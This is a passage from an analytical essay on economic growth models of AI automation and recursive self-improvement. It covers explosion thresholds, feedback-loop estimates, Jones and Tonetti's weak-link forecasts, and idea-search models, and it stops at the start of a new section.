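If only software improves, its growth slows by 29 percent with every doubling and eventually fades away. The same happens if only chips improve. When both improve together, growth speeds up by 41 percent with every doubling, so efficiency reaches infinity at a finite date. This happens because progress in each field helps the other enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research in both. Davidson and Halperin call this the technological feedback loop. Research in other fields, such as materials or manufacturing, is also part of this loop, because machine researchers speed it up and its results make the whole economy more productive.

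The economic feedback loop runs through money. Better technology raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and data centres, which run more machine researchers. This can happen inside a single company long before it shows up in GDP. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider it obvious that AI companies already benefit in this way, since better models bring in more money for chips and data. (So far the loop runs partly on credit. The revenue of these companies has roughly tripled each year, but outside investors still finance most of their spending.)

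### The explosion condition

Let machines do a share fS of the tasks in software research, fH in hardware research, fA in all other research, and fY of the work that people would otherwise do in producing goods and services. The difficulty parameters are dS, dH and dA. Here α is the share of income that already goes to ordinary capital such as buildings and conventional machines, about a third. Growth is explosive if

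fY + fS/dS + fH/dH + fA/((1 − α) dA) > 1

The terms come from considering a 1 percent rise in machine labour, defined as software efficiency times chip efficiency times the amount of capital.

Software research then rises by fS percent, because machines do only a share fS of it. Since further improvements are harder to find, software efficiency eventually rises by fS/dS percent. Chips improve by fH/dH percent for the same reason. General technology improves by fA/dA percent, which raises output. The extra output pays for more capital, which raises output again, and capital ends up fA/((1 − α) dA) percent higher. Machines in offices and factories raise capital by a further fY percent.

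All four gains add to machine labour. If together they raise it by more than the initial 1 percent, each round of the loop produces a larger increase than the last, and growth keeps accelerating.

Davidson and Halperin set dS to 1, dH to 0.2 and dA to 3.1, based on how much research past improvements took. With α at a third, the last term is fA/(0.67 × 3.1), or 0.48 fA, and the condition becomes

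fY + fS + 5 fH + 0.48 fA > 1

The thresholds follow by division:

| Where machines take over tasks | Total | Share needed for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 7.48 f | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 f | 17% |
| Hardware research alone | 5 f | 20% |
| Software research alone | f | just out of reach, even at 100% |
| General research alone | 0.48 f | impossible |

General research has a difficulty parameter close to Jones's estimate for the whole economy, and automating it alone falls well short of making growth explode, as the single-equation model would predict. The thresholds are low almost entirely because of hardware. With dH at 0.2, chips have improved five times as fast as the research effort behind them has grown, so a small amount of automation in hardware research has a large effect. If chips were as hard to improve as software, the threshold for automation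 everywhere would rise from 13 to 29 percent.

These thresholds seem too low. Chip designers have relied on design software for decades, and better chips make that software run faster, yet chip progress has not exploded. Either the software performed far less than a fifth of the research, or something in the benchmark makes explosive growth too easy to reach.

The benchmark sets the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 1, so no human task becomes a bottleneck. Davidson and Halperin extend the model to include bottlenecks and find that growth can still explode if automation advances fast enough.

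### A singularity within six years

Davidson and Halperin also simulate an economy in which machines do all software research but only 5 percent of the tasks everywhere else. When they calibrate it to recent trends in AI progress, the economy reaches a singularity within six years.

The 5 percent matters because full automation of software research contributes exactly 1 to the explosion condition, which is enough for steady growth but not for an explosion. The other sectors add 0.05 × (1 + 5 + 0.48), or 0.32, of which 0.25 comes from hardware. The total of 1.32 is comfortably above the threshold of 1, but it is sensitive to how hard software is to improve. If dS were 1.5 instead of 1, software would contribute 0.67, the total would be 0.99, and growth would not explode. Making chips harder to improve has less effect, since the total would still be 1.12 with dH at 1.

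Six years is much shorter than the century that a singularity took in the example with 2 percent growth and φ = 0.5, mainly because growth starts much faster. In that example, the time to the singularity was 1/(φ × the starting growth rate). Cunningham and colleagues take the efficiency of AI algorithms to triple each year, a continuous growth rate of 110 percent. At that rate, the same formula gives less than two years instead of 100. If efficiency only doubled each year, a lower estimate that Trammell and Korinek cite, the formula would give less than three years.

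GDP would take off much later than AI. In this scenario, a 1 percent increase in machine labour eventually raises output by only about 0.07 percent (0.05 + 0.05 × 0.48), so a millionfold increase would less than triple it. Output goes to infinity in the simulation, but most of the rise comes at the very end, where the equations are least believable. This kind of simulation is better evidence that AI research could be self-reinforcing than that GDP will be enormous in six years.

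### Machines that make more machines

Setting fY to 1 and the other shares to zero also gives a total of exactly 1. In this case, machines make all the goods and people do all the research, which Aghion and colleagues had already shown leads to a Type I explosion.

Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not. If each robot can build one robot a year, the number of robots doubles in a year. If robots improve so that each can build two the next year, the number triples. No amount of investment can make the human workforce grow that fast.

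A common objection is that natural resources would limit growth, since robots can't make more land. Trammell and Korinek answer with a model in which resources remain essential and earn 5 percent of income, slightly more than they do today. With technology improving by 1 percent a year, growth is 1.5 percent when capital earns a third of income, as in Zeira's model. If machines replace people and capital earns 95 percent, growth rises to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 percent. Land keeps growth from accelerating forever in this case, but growth is still thirteen times as fast. Resources could become scarcer than their present share of income suggests, though humanity still uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the earth's surface.

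Automated production also does not require a sudden breakthrough in AI. Suppose engineers know how to build a robot that can do any job, but it costs too much for anyone to buy. If wages keep rising and the robot's price doesn't, firms will eventually find it cheaper than a worker. Trammell and Korinek infer that rapid growth will probably arrive at some point, even if current data show no sign of it.

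Automating research alone has a weaker effect in their model because people still make all the goods. With an economy-wide difficulty parameter of about 3 and a constant population, growth eventually fades, but a boom could come first. If AI software were as efficient as the human brain, which by one estimate performs about a million billion operations a second, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The chips' total capacity had been doubling every ten months. A boom of that size might speed up the invention of machines that can do the rest of people's work.

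Research may also be easier for machines than for people. As a larger fraction of the population went into research, the average ability of researchers probably fell, which makes ideas look harder to find than they are. An AI company can avoid this by copying its best model. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that correcting for this effect lowers the difficulty parameter from about 3 to about 1.7. It would still have to be below 1 for automated research to produce explosive growth by itself. A single large AI system might also coordinate its work better than thousands of separate researchers.

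Trammell and Korinek's emphasis on production seems at odds with Davidson and Halperin's low thresholds for research, even though Korinek co-wrote both papers. Most of the difference comes from which research each model describes. Trammell and Korinek's main calculation uses the average difficulty of all research, and they note that growth could easily explode if semiconductors were the only technology that mattered. Davidson and Halperin work out what happens when semiconductors are one technology among several.

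Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu set out much of the case for an explosion in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), a review of the arguments on both sides. They started from increasing returns, meaning that doubling the number of workers and machines more than doubles output, because a larger workforce also has more ideas. For most of history, higher output also fed more people, who then had more ideas. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) illustrates the resulting acceleration with world population, which took about 140 years to double from 800 million in 1760, then 60 years to double again and 40 years to double once more.

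The loop broke when richer families stopped having more children. AI workers would restore it, because a richer economy can build more of them. Erdil and Besiroglu thought it plausible that AI able to do most human work would make growth about ten times as fast, but they didn't think high confidence was warranted. Their main doubts included regulation and physical bottlenecks.

### Software that improves itself

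Building a chip factory takes years, but an AI company can use a better training method almost immediately. Much of the work published in 2026 is therefore about whether software research could sustain an explosion with the supply of chips held fixed.

Whether growth explodes depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles. In the simplest case, r is 1/dS. Once machines do all the research, each doubling of software efficiency doubles the research force and multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1 − 1/r). With each doubling, the growth rate stays the same if r is 1, halves if r is 0.5, and rises by 41 percent if r is 2.

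The r values of different loops add up, just like the terms of the explosion condition. Forethought, where Davidson works, puts r at around 1 or slightly more for software, about 4 for chip design, and robustly above 1 for chip production by robots. It also gives rough odds that AI progress would accelerate after full automation:

| Feedback loops at work | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|
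| Software | 50% |
| Chip design | 65% |
| Chip production | 80% |
| Software and chip design | 75% |
| All three | 90% |

Some experts believe the current kind of chip is nearing fundamental limits, which is a reason for caution about chip design. The odds are judgements rather than measurements, and they leave out regulation and any deliberate attempt to slow AI down.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, find a strong software loop somewhat more plausible, though they worry about where it would lead. Their co-authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast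 within about a year and a half.

The timing depends on r and on how fast software is improving to begin with. In a bare version of the loop, in which full automation happens all at once and machine labour is the only input to research, a tenfold speed-up takes:

| Improvement in software at the start | r = 1.2 | r = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency triples each year | 4.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Efficiency rises tenfold each year | 2.3 years | 0.8 years |

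Both starting speeds come from published estimates, so a year and a half is within the range but towards its fast end. The assumption that r stays above 1 for long enough is more fragile, because nobody has data on how hard the later improvements would be. Even at r = 1.9, software efficiency would have to rise more than a hundredfold before progress became ten times as fast, and at r = 1.2 it would have to rise a millionfold.

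Chan and colleagues name other obstacles besides rising difficulty. One is the computing power needed for experiments. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software alone cannot produce an explosion. Researchers can often learn what they need from small experiments, but nobody knows how much progress those can support. Some tasks may also be hard to automate, and good training data may be scarce in fields where checking an answer is slow or expensive.

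The case for taking the loop seriously rests partly on scale. Once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading company's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. Automation is also moving quickly. Anthropic reported that AI completed 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. If that figure measured fS, software research would contribute only 0.26 to the explosion condition, but that would be a large increase in five months.

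### How strong the loop is today

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop directly, without waiting for full automation, by estimating how much a better model speeds up the research that leads to the next one. They measure model capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into a single score.

In the past, algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. So 1 percent more research input seems to make algorithms about 1 percent more efficient, which corresponds to an r of 1. That 1 percent efficiency gain adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. For the feedback loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must raise research input by at least 1 percent, or about 15 percent for each full point.

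Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. If switching to the newer model made Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive, the loop would sustain itself.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Early in 2025, studies had not shown conclusively that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic engineers estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive, and over the same period the company's models had gained 16 points. That is productivity growth of about 9 percent a point. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have had to become nearly twelve times as productive.

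At 9 percent a point, each 1 percent improvement in algorithms leads to a further 0.56 percent, which leads to another 0.32 percent, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 percent. The loop more than doubles the effect of everything else that goes into research, but it would die out if research stopped gaining people and chips.

The 9 percent could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, and writing code faster speeds up only part of research. On the other hand, a recent rise would not show up in an average over 16 points, and they believe each new model now helps research more than earlier ones did. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. The estimate is therefore decent evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining over the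 period as a whole, but weak evidence about how strong it will be in a year.

### Faster growth without a singularity

All these models treat feedback as instantaneous. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows how much depends on this assumption. In practice, improvement comes in rounds, as each AI system helps to build the next. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

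An example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows how automated research could make growth explode. Suppose computer speeds double in two years, and the researchers who achieve this are programs running on those computers. After each doubling the researchers work twice as fast, so the next one takes half as long, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

Now suppose that no round can take less than a month. The first five doublings take just under four years, and after that computers double in speed every month. Their speed never becomes infinite, but it grows about 4,000-fold each year.

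Ord proves that this holds in general. If improvement comes in separate rounds, a singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough, however large the gains per round. That seems hard to achieve in practice, since training runs for the largest models can last three months or more. Companies can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but Ord expects each kind of improvement to reach some minimum time.

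Ord finds it plausible that growth would first accelerate as machines took over from people, then settle at a much faster steady rate, and finally level off as AI approached some limit. Accelerating growth would therefore not show that a singularity lay ahead. A growth rate that rose from 10 percent a month to 20 and then 30 would be as consistent with Ord's path as with a singularity.

This weakens the literal prediction of a singularity within six years but only slightly weakens the case for very fast growth, since the equations have to fail before the predicted singularity anyway. Ord also points out that Davidson and Halperin's model may be too cautious in that its AI researchers become cheaper and more numerous but never more intelligent.

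A larger problem for economic growth is that AI could become much better at AI research without becoming much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output across the economy. A computer can quickly check whether a new algorithm runs faster, so AI can learn from millions of attempts. Finding out whether a drug works or a factory is well run takes far longer. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term, with rapid gains in fields such as software and mathematics and slow gains in messier work.

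Even in the narrow loop, progress may come in spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each using half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process a thousand times as efficient almost doubles the efficiency of the whole, and then the gains stop until AI learns to improve the other process. A company in the middle of such a spurt could measure a loop strength well above the threshold and still be close to the end of the acceleration.

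## The case that growth speeds up slowly

Jones calculates that if the software loop ran its full course and everyone had unlimited free software, the United States would be about 2 percent richer. Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP, and when everything else stays scarce, an infinite supply of one good raises GDP by roughly that good's current share.

The calculation uses the task model with σ below 1. Take a group of tasks that accounts for a share s of GDP, make its output infinite and leave everything else as it was. Total output then rises by a factor of

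(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, and software's 2 percent gives 1/0.98, a gain of 2 percent.

Advanced AI would do far more than today's software does. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, therefore apply the same formula to all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. They assume that this work earns a third of GDP. In the published version of Jones's essay, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs. The formula gives these gains:

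| Work that becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Cognitive work, a third of GDP | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Cognitive work, half of GDP | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3, which gives a gain of 19 percent (they print 18 because of a rounding error). The essay's figure is also 19 percent, which implies σ = 0.2 if the calculation covers half of all inputs.

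These gains are probably too low, because the formula leaves the replaced office workers idle. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the 19 percent gain could rise to as much as 78 percent. An accountant can't quickly become an electrician, so the actual gain would fall somewhere in between. Either way, it is a one-time gain. How fast the economy grows depends on how quickly tasks pass from people to machines, and Jones and Tonetti try to estimate that pace from the historical record.

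### Why the switch itself gains nothing

In the simplest simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines never improve at the tasks they already do. Jones and Tonetti drop this restriction. In their model, the output of task i is

Yᵢ = mᵢKᵢ + hᵢLᵢ

where mᵢ is the productivity of machines at that task and hᵢ is the productivity of people. Both can differ from task to task and change at any speed. Within a task, machines and people are perfect substitutes. Between tasks, σ is 0.3, so every task is a potential weak link. A better computer raises m for the tasks that computers do. It doesn't make people any better at the other tasks, though it may raise their pay by making their part of the work scarcer.

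A firm hands a task to a machine once the machine costs no more than a worker. Say a worker does the task for $100 a day, while a machine costs $200 a day and its cost halves every ten years. After ten years the two cost the same, so the firm switches but saves nothing at first. Ten years later the machine costs $50 a day, and the firm saves half of what it would pay the worker.

How much growth comes from automation depends on what is counted. The switch to a machine contributes nothing by itself, but automation can account for most of growth if the machine's later improvement is included. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much growth comes from new firms, since Google contributed very little in its first year and a great deal afterwards.

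The initial saving from automating a task is zero only if machines get cheaper smoothly. If a new AI model could suddenly do for $1 what a worker does for $100, the firm would save $99 on the first day. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that abrupt automation brings such a jump, but their accounting assumes the smooth case. That assumption seems reasonable for tractors, but less clearly so for language models.

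### Seventy years of automation, according to ChatGPT

With smooth automation, productivity growth splits into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + s × gap

Here s is capital's share of income, and the gap is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. The baseline includes people getting better at their tasks and everything else that affects productivity, such as higher quality or a worse allocation of resources.

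Official statistics don't include the baseline or the gap, so Jones and Tonetti infer them from the term C in F(BK, CL), which measures the effective productivity of labour. In American private business, C grew by 2.3 percent a year between 1950 and 2023. Automation raises C by θ/(1 − σ) a year, where θ is again the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Jones and Tonetti put θ at 1.7 percent. Dividing that by 0.7, the value of 1 − σ, gives automation a contribution of 2.4 percent a year, which leaves a baseline of −0.1 percent.

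TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year and capital earned 35 percent of income, so the gap between the rates at which machines and people improved has to be about 1.3/0.35, or 3.6 percentage points a year before rounding. Machines improved quickly, while people hardly improved at all. The figure for people excludes gains from more schooling, which the official data already remove. Jones and Tonetti argue that, without a computer, a graduate today would probably be only slightly better than one from 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices.

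The inference assumes that newly automated tasks use, on average, at least as much labour as the other tasks that people still do. If they use more, automation explains more of the growth in C, and the true gap is larger than 3.6 points. Jones and Tonetti defend the assumption with Moravec's paradox, which says that tasks people find hard, such as complex calculations, tend to be easy for machines, while walking and seeing are easy for people but hard for machines. People spend a lot of time on tasks they are slow at, so machines should tend to take over the tasks that use more labour first. This argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

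The estimate of θ is much less reliable. No agency records when each task in the economy was automated, so Jones and Tonetti used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and writes reports, instead of paying a team of research assistants. For each sector, they asked it to list a hundred or more essential tasks that people could do in principle and that already existed decades ago, such as engine assembly in car manufacturing. Then they asked what percentage of each task machines did in each decade, and took the average. The estimated automated share for private business was 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023.

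The same exercise was repeated for agriculture from 1950 and for four industries from 1987 to 2017. The last column shows how much TFP growth each sector would have lost if machines had taken over no new tasks after the starting year.

| Sector | θ | TFP growth | Gap, at least | Growth lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.7% | 1.2% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| Agriculture | 2.0% | 3.3% | 3.2 points | 28% |
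| Computers | 4.2% | 12.8% | 9.5 points | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 2.4% | 1.7% | 5.5 points | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1.6% | 1.7% | 8.5 points | 50% |
| Software | 3.2% | 1.8% | 3.8 points | 50% |

The 87 percent is the most striking number. If automation had stopped in 1950, machines would have kept improving, but only at the tasks they already did. Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing, instead of rising to 42 percent. The 3.6-point gap would then have added little to growth, because it would have applied to almost none of the economy's spending. Growth continued because machines kept taking over new tasks.

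The losses are smaller for the four industries mainly because the calculation ends in 1987, which leaves less time for them to accumulate. The thought experiment also assumes that machines would have improved at the same speed regardless, though Jones and Tonetti concede that inventors would presumably have changed what they worked on.

Little of this holds if ChatGPT got the dates wrong. With θ at half its estimated value, the gap in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and in software it turns negative. In the January 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. In March they said they would refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to obtain margins of error. The instructions need some refining, since the ones printed for car manufacturing ask ChatGPT to consider what fraction of farms had automated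 each task.

The results are less sensitive to σ. At σ = 0.1, private business still loses at least 57 percent of its growth. At σ = 0.5 it loses 134 percent, so productivity would have fallen. Jones and Tonetti support a low σ with outside estimates and with computers' share of total income. That share rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent, even as computing power grew rapidly. If σ were above 1, the share should have kept rising.

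### Two futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti let research drive automation, which Aghion and colleagues had simply assumed. A fixed fraction of output pays for research, R, and new ideas follow

Ȧ ∝ R A^φ

with φ at −2. Because research uses the same goods as the rest of the economy, any automation in producing goods automates research too. Every 1 percent more ideas makes machines about 4 percent more productive at their tasks and people half a percent more productive. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti call this the flywheel.

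In one of two runs of the model, both starting in 2020, AI continues the historical pattern of private business, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth rises slowly from 2 percent to 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, income per person is only 13 percent higher than it would have been with steady growth.

In the other run, machines in every sector improve as they have in the computer sector, gaining 9.5 points a year. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

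That exception is a matter of assumption, so Jones and Tonetti try three versions of each run:

| Tasks left to people in the long run | Capital's share of income | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 3% for ever | Falls to zero | 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve |
| A share that shrinks towards zero | Stays around 36% | High if history continues, explosive with computer-like progress |
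| None after some date | Rises to 100% | Explosive |

If history continues, growth is indistinguishable across the three versions for about 75 years, so whether robots will ever do work such as running a kindergarten makes no visible difference to growth this century. In the computer run, it makes a difference within a few decades.

The computer run has the economy growing at 4.2 percent in 2020, about twice the actual rate, so its starting date has passed without the break it describes. The 2060 singularity is better understood as coming about 40 years after machines everywhere start improving like computers, whenever that happens.

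### Where the slowness comes from

Jones and Tonetti summarise the flywheel in one number, Φ, which plays the same role as γ in the model by Aghion and colleagues. Ideas are hard to find at φ = −2, so 1 percent more output eventually yields only a third of a percent more ideas. If history continues, 1 percent more ideas eventually raises output by about 2.9 percent, and multiplying the two effects gives a Φ of 0.95. With computer-like machines, 1 percent more ideas eventually raises output by about 6.2 percent, and Φ is 2.06.

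At 0.95, Φ is just below the threshold of 1 for explosive growth. An initial gain of 1 percent eventually grows to 20 percent, and the long-run growth rate is

gy = Φn/(1 − Φ) = 0.95 × 1%/0.05 = 19%

where gy is the growth of income per person and n is population growth, set at 1 percent. So even the "slow" future is heading for growth of 19 percent a year. It just takes centuries to get anywhere near it.

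Weak links are the main reason growth speeds up slowly. Once capital's share of income is steady, income per person grows only as fast as the effective productivity of labour, and automation contributes θ/(1 − σ) to that growth. At σ = 0.3, raising growth from 2 to 4 percent through automation means raising θ from 1.7 to 3.1 percent. That increase has to come from research, which at φ = −2 responds only weakly to extra spending. In the computer run, the full model takes about 40 years to reach the singularity, compared with 23 years for a simplified equation without weak links.

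The 19 percent figure deserves little trust. It assumes that the population grows by 1 percent a year forever; with a constant population, growth would eventually fade to zero. The figure is also extremely sensitive to Φ. If Φ were 0.9, long-run growth would be 9 percent, and in the January version Φ was above 1, so growth exploded. Jones and Tonetti also give a shortcut formula that links Φ to the pace of automation. Halving θ in that formula lowers Φ to about 0.57 and long-run growth to 1.3 percent.

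The forecast for the next few decades has been steadier. Income in 2060 is 19 percent above trend in the January forecast and 13 percent above trend in the March one. Slides that Jones presented in May show a similar slow scenario, but growth in the fast scenario now reaches 13 percent by 2040 instead of just under 10 percent.

Even the modest acceleration in the slow run may come partly from an odd assumption. The accounting gave a baseline of −0.1 percent. Jones and Tonetti assume, by introspection, that people improve by 0.5 percent a year, so something else must have subtracted 0.6 points. The simulation gradually removes this unexplained drag. Growth rises by only half a point by 2075, so removing the drag could account for much of the rise.

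### Whether AI breaks the pattern

All of this extrapolates from earlier technologies such as tractors, assembly lines and spreadsheets. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that AI has broken from that trend, because each older machine did one job, while what an AI system learns on one task now carries over to others. Jones and Tonetti's data would barely show such a break, since they end in 2017 for most industries and in 2023 for private business. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match typical workers at general labour by about 2030 and growth to reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

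Jones and Tonetti included the computer run partly to allow for a break with the past, but it is a much milder break than this one. For automation to raise growth to 30 percent at σ = 0.3, machines would have to take over about a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year, even with no shortage of machines. Compare how long people would take to lose half of the tasks they still do:

| Pace of automation | θ | Time to halve the human tasks |
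|---|---|---|
| Private business since 1950 | 1.7% | 41 years |
| Computer sector, 1987–2017 | 4.2% | 17 years |
| Needed for 30% growth | about 20% | 3.5 years |

The model does not rule out the last row. AI has arguably been moving at roughly that speed in programming and mathematics. The evidence for that speed in physical work is much weaker, and Bayesian Investor mostly infers it from progress on cognitive benchmarks and some promising work on robot dexterity. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after the 2005 driverless race organised by DARPA, the American military's research agency. He also points to radiologists. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them, yet there are now more of them and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job.

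Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to weak links rather than dates. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI will progress. Bayesian Investor replies, in effect, that the two questions can't be separated. Once machines can do all the work, human labour can't be the weak link, and σ no longer holds growth back in the way Jones and Tonetti describe. Other limits, such as energy, would then apply.

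The model does predict that full automation makes growth explode even at a low σ, but only if every task is automated. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that may need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor thinks that if any such tasks remain, industrial expansion won't depend on them. They may not limit the number of factories, but they could still limit GDP growth. If nursing stays scarce while manufactured goods become nearly free, slow progress in nursing drags down measured growth through Baumol's cost disease.

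Another worry is that the model has a fixed list of tasks, when much of today's work didn't exist in 1950. Jones and Tonetti reply that new technology mostly brings new ways of doing old tasks. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and now with a GPS-guided tractor. In a weak-link economy, adding tasks could even lower output, because each added task can hold up production. Jones and Tonetti also explored a version with new products that need new tasks, and report that it was much more complicated and made many of the same predictions.

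Even if growth speeds up slowly, Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. But he also allows that AI might do no more than keep American growth from slowing for a while longer, as electricity, semiconductors and the internet may have done.

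## The case that AI raises growth only for a time, or lowers it

In Jones and Tonetti's model, all kinds of new ideas simply add to A, whether a slightly better battery or an entirely new way to store energy. But AI could change which kinds of ideas people look for, and how long a new idea earns money before a better one replaces it. In models that include these choices, a faster supply of ideas can raise growth only for a time, or lower it.

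### Better search through old ideas

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, treat new ideas as combinations of old ones. Each researcher can draw on A^φ of the A existing ideas, where φ is between 0 and 1. With 100 existing ideas and φ = 0.5, a researcher can draw on 10 and combine them in 2^10, or 1,024, ways. With 400 existing ideas, the researcher can draw on 20, which allows more than a million combinations.

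If Z is the number of combinations within reach, most of them useless, a researcher's yearly discoveries are proportional to

(Z^b − 1)/b

where b measures the power of the search. As b approaches zero, the formula becomes the natural logarithm of Z, which is 0.69 A^φ. That is the ordinary idea production function, with the same φ. AI raises b by predicting which combinations are worth trying. For example, the company Atomwise uses deep learning to predict which molecules might work as drugs.

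Even a small rise in b has dramatic effects eventually. With φ at 0.5 and the constant of proportionality set to 1, a single researcher would add this much to the stock each year:

| Existing ideas | Combinations within reach | Growth, b = 0 | Growth, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,024 | 6.9% | 10% |
| 400 | about 1 million | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| 2,500 | about 10^15 | 1.4% | 12% |
| 10,000 | about 10^30 | 0.7% | 102% |

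If b stayed above zero, growth would eventually rise without limit. Agrawal and colleagues instead assume that b falls back towards zero, because the number of combinations grows so fast that it overwhelms any search tool. Growth then speeds up for a while and returns to n/(1 − φ). They say this assumption appeals to them partly because it avoids unbounded growth rates. So the model doesn't really explain why AI's boost should be temporary. The boost would last if search tools improved as fast as the number of combinations grew.

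AI does raise long-run growth in this model if it gives each researcher access to more existing knowledge, as better search engines for scientific papers might. This would raise φ, and an increase from 0.5 to 0.6 would raise the long-run growth rate by a quarter.

AI also makes teams more valuable. Two researchers who each know 10 different ideas have 20 between them. Without AI, they find twice as much together as one of them would alone, but at b = 0.1 they find three times as much.

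Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, describe AI as a tool that helps researchers search rather than replaces them. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, splits the work into four stages: choosing a question, forming an idea, designing a candidate and testing it. AI currently helps most with design. It can screen billions of molecules, but clinical trials still take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion per drug.

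This is a more concrete reason to expect the boost to run out. (The formula itself doesn't quite deliver it. Oettl multiplies the four stages together, so a hundredfold gain in design makes research a hundred times as productive, however slow the trials are. For testing to become a real bottleneck, σ has to be below 1.)

### Growth that settles, collapses or explodes

*Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) gives AI its own idea production function. Better AI makes researchers in every other field more productive, and discoveries in other fields do the same for AI researchers. People still do all the research. Because they sometimes duplicate each other's work, a 1 percent increase in effective researchers yields only 0.8 percent more new ideas.

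In the main case, the difficulty parameter is 3.1 for general ideas and 0.4 for AI. A 1 percent larger AI stock eventually yields 0.26 percent (0.8/3.1) more general ideas, and each extra percent of general ideas yields 2 percent (0.8/0.4) more AI. One pass through this loop therefore turns a 1 percent gain into a 0.52 percent gain, so growth settles down.

Almeida and colleagues try five combinations of parameters. A negative difficulty parameter means that each advance makes the next percentage improvement easier.

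| Difficulty, general ideas | Difficulty, AI | Growth in researchers | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 0.4 | 1% a year | General ideas settle at 1.6% growth, AI at 5.2% |
| 3.1 | 0.4 | −1% a year | General ideas shrink by 1.6% a year, AI by 5.2% |
| 3.1 | −0.4 | −1% a year | Explosion, except from special starting points |
| −1 | −2 | 1% a year | Explosion |
| −1 | −2 | −1% a year | Explosion |

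As written, the model only adds to the stock of ideas, so the collapse in the second row can't happen. If the number of researchers keeps falling, growth fades to zero and the stock levels off, as it does without AI.

Almeida and colleagues conclude that an explosion would need very specific and perhaps unlikely parameter values, and that it isn't imminent. But their main case isn't far from the threshold for one. They take the 0.4 for AI from estimates for the semiconductor industry, where Jones uses 0.2, as do Davidson and Halperin. With 0.2, one pass through the loop turns 1 percent into 1.03 percent, and growth explodes, though slowly at first.

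The boost also lasts longer than "temporary" suggests. In a simulation using projected American population growth, AI ideas boom for about a decade and then slow. At the end of the century, general ideas are still growing by 2.6 percent a year, about twice as fast as TFP has grown in American business since 1950.

The model leaves out AI that could do all human work, which Almeida and colleagues regarded as science fiction in January 2024. That view is harder to defend now that AI has taken over part of Anthropic's research.

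### When faster innovation discourages inventors

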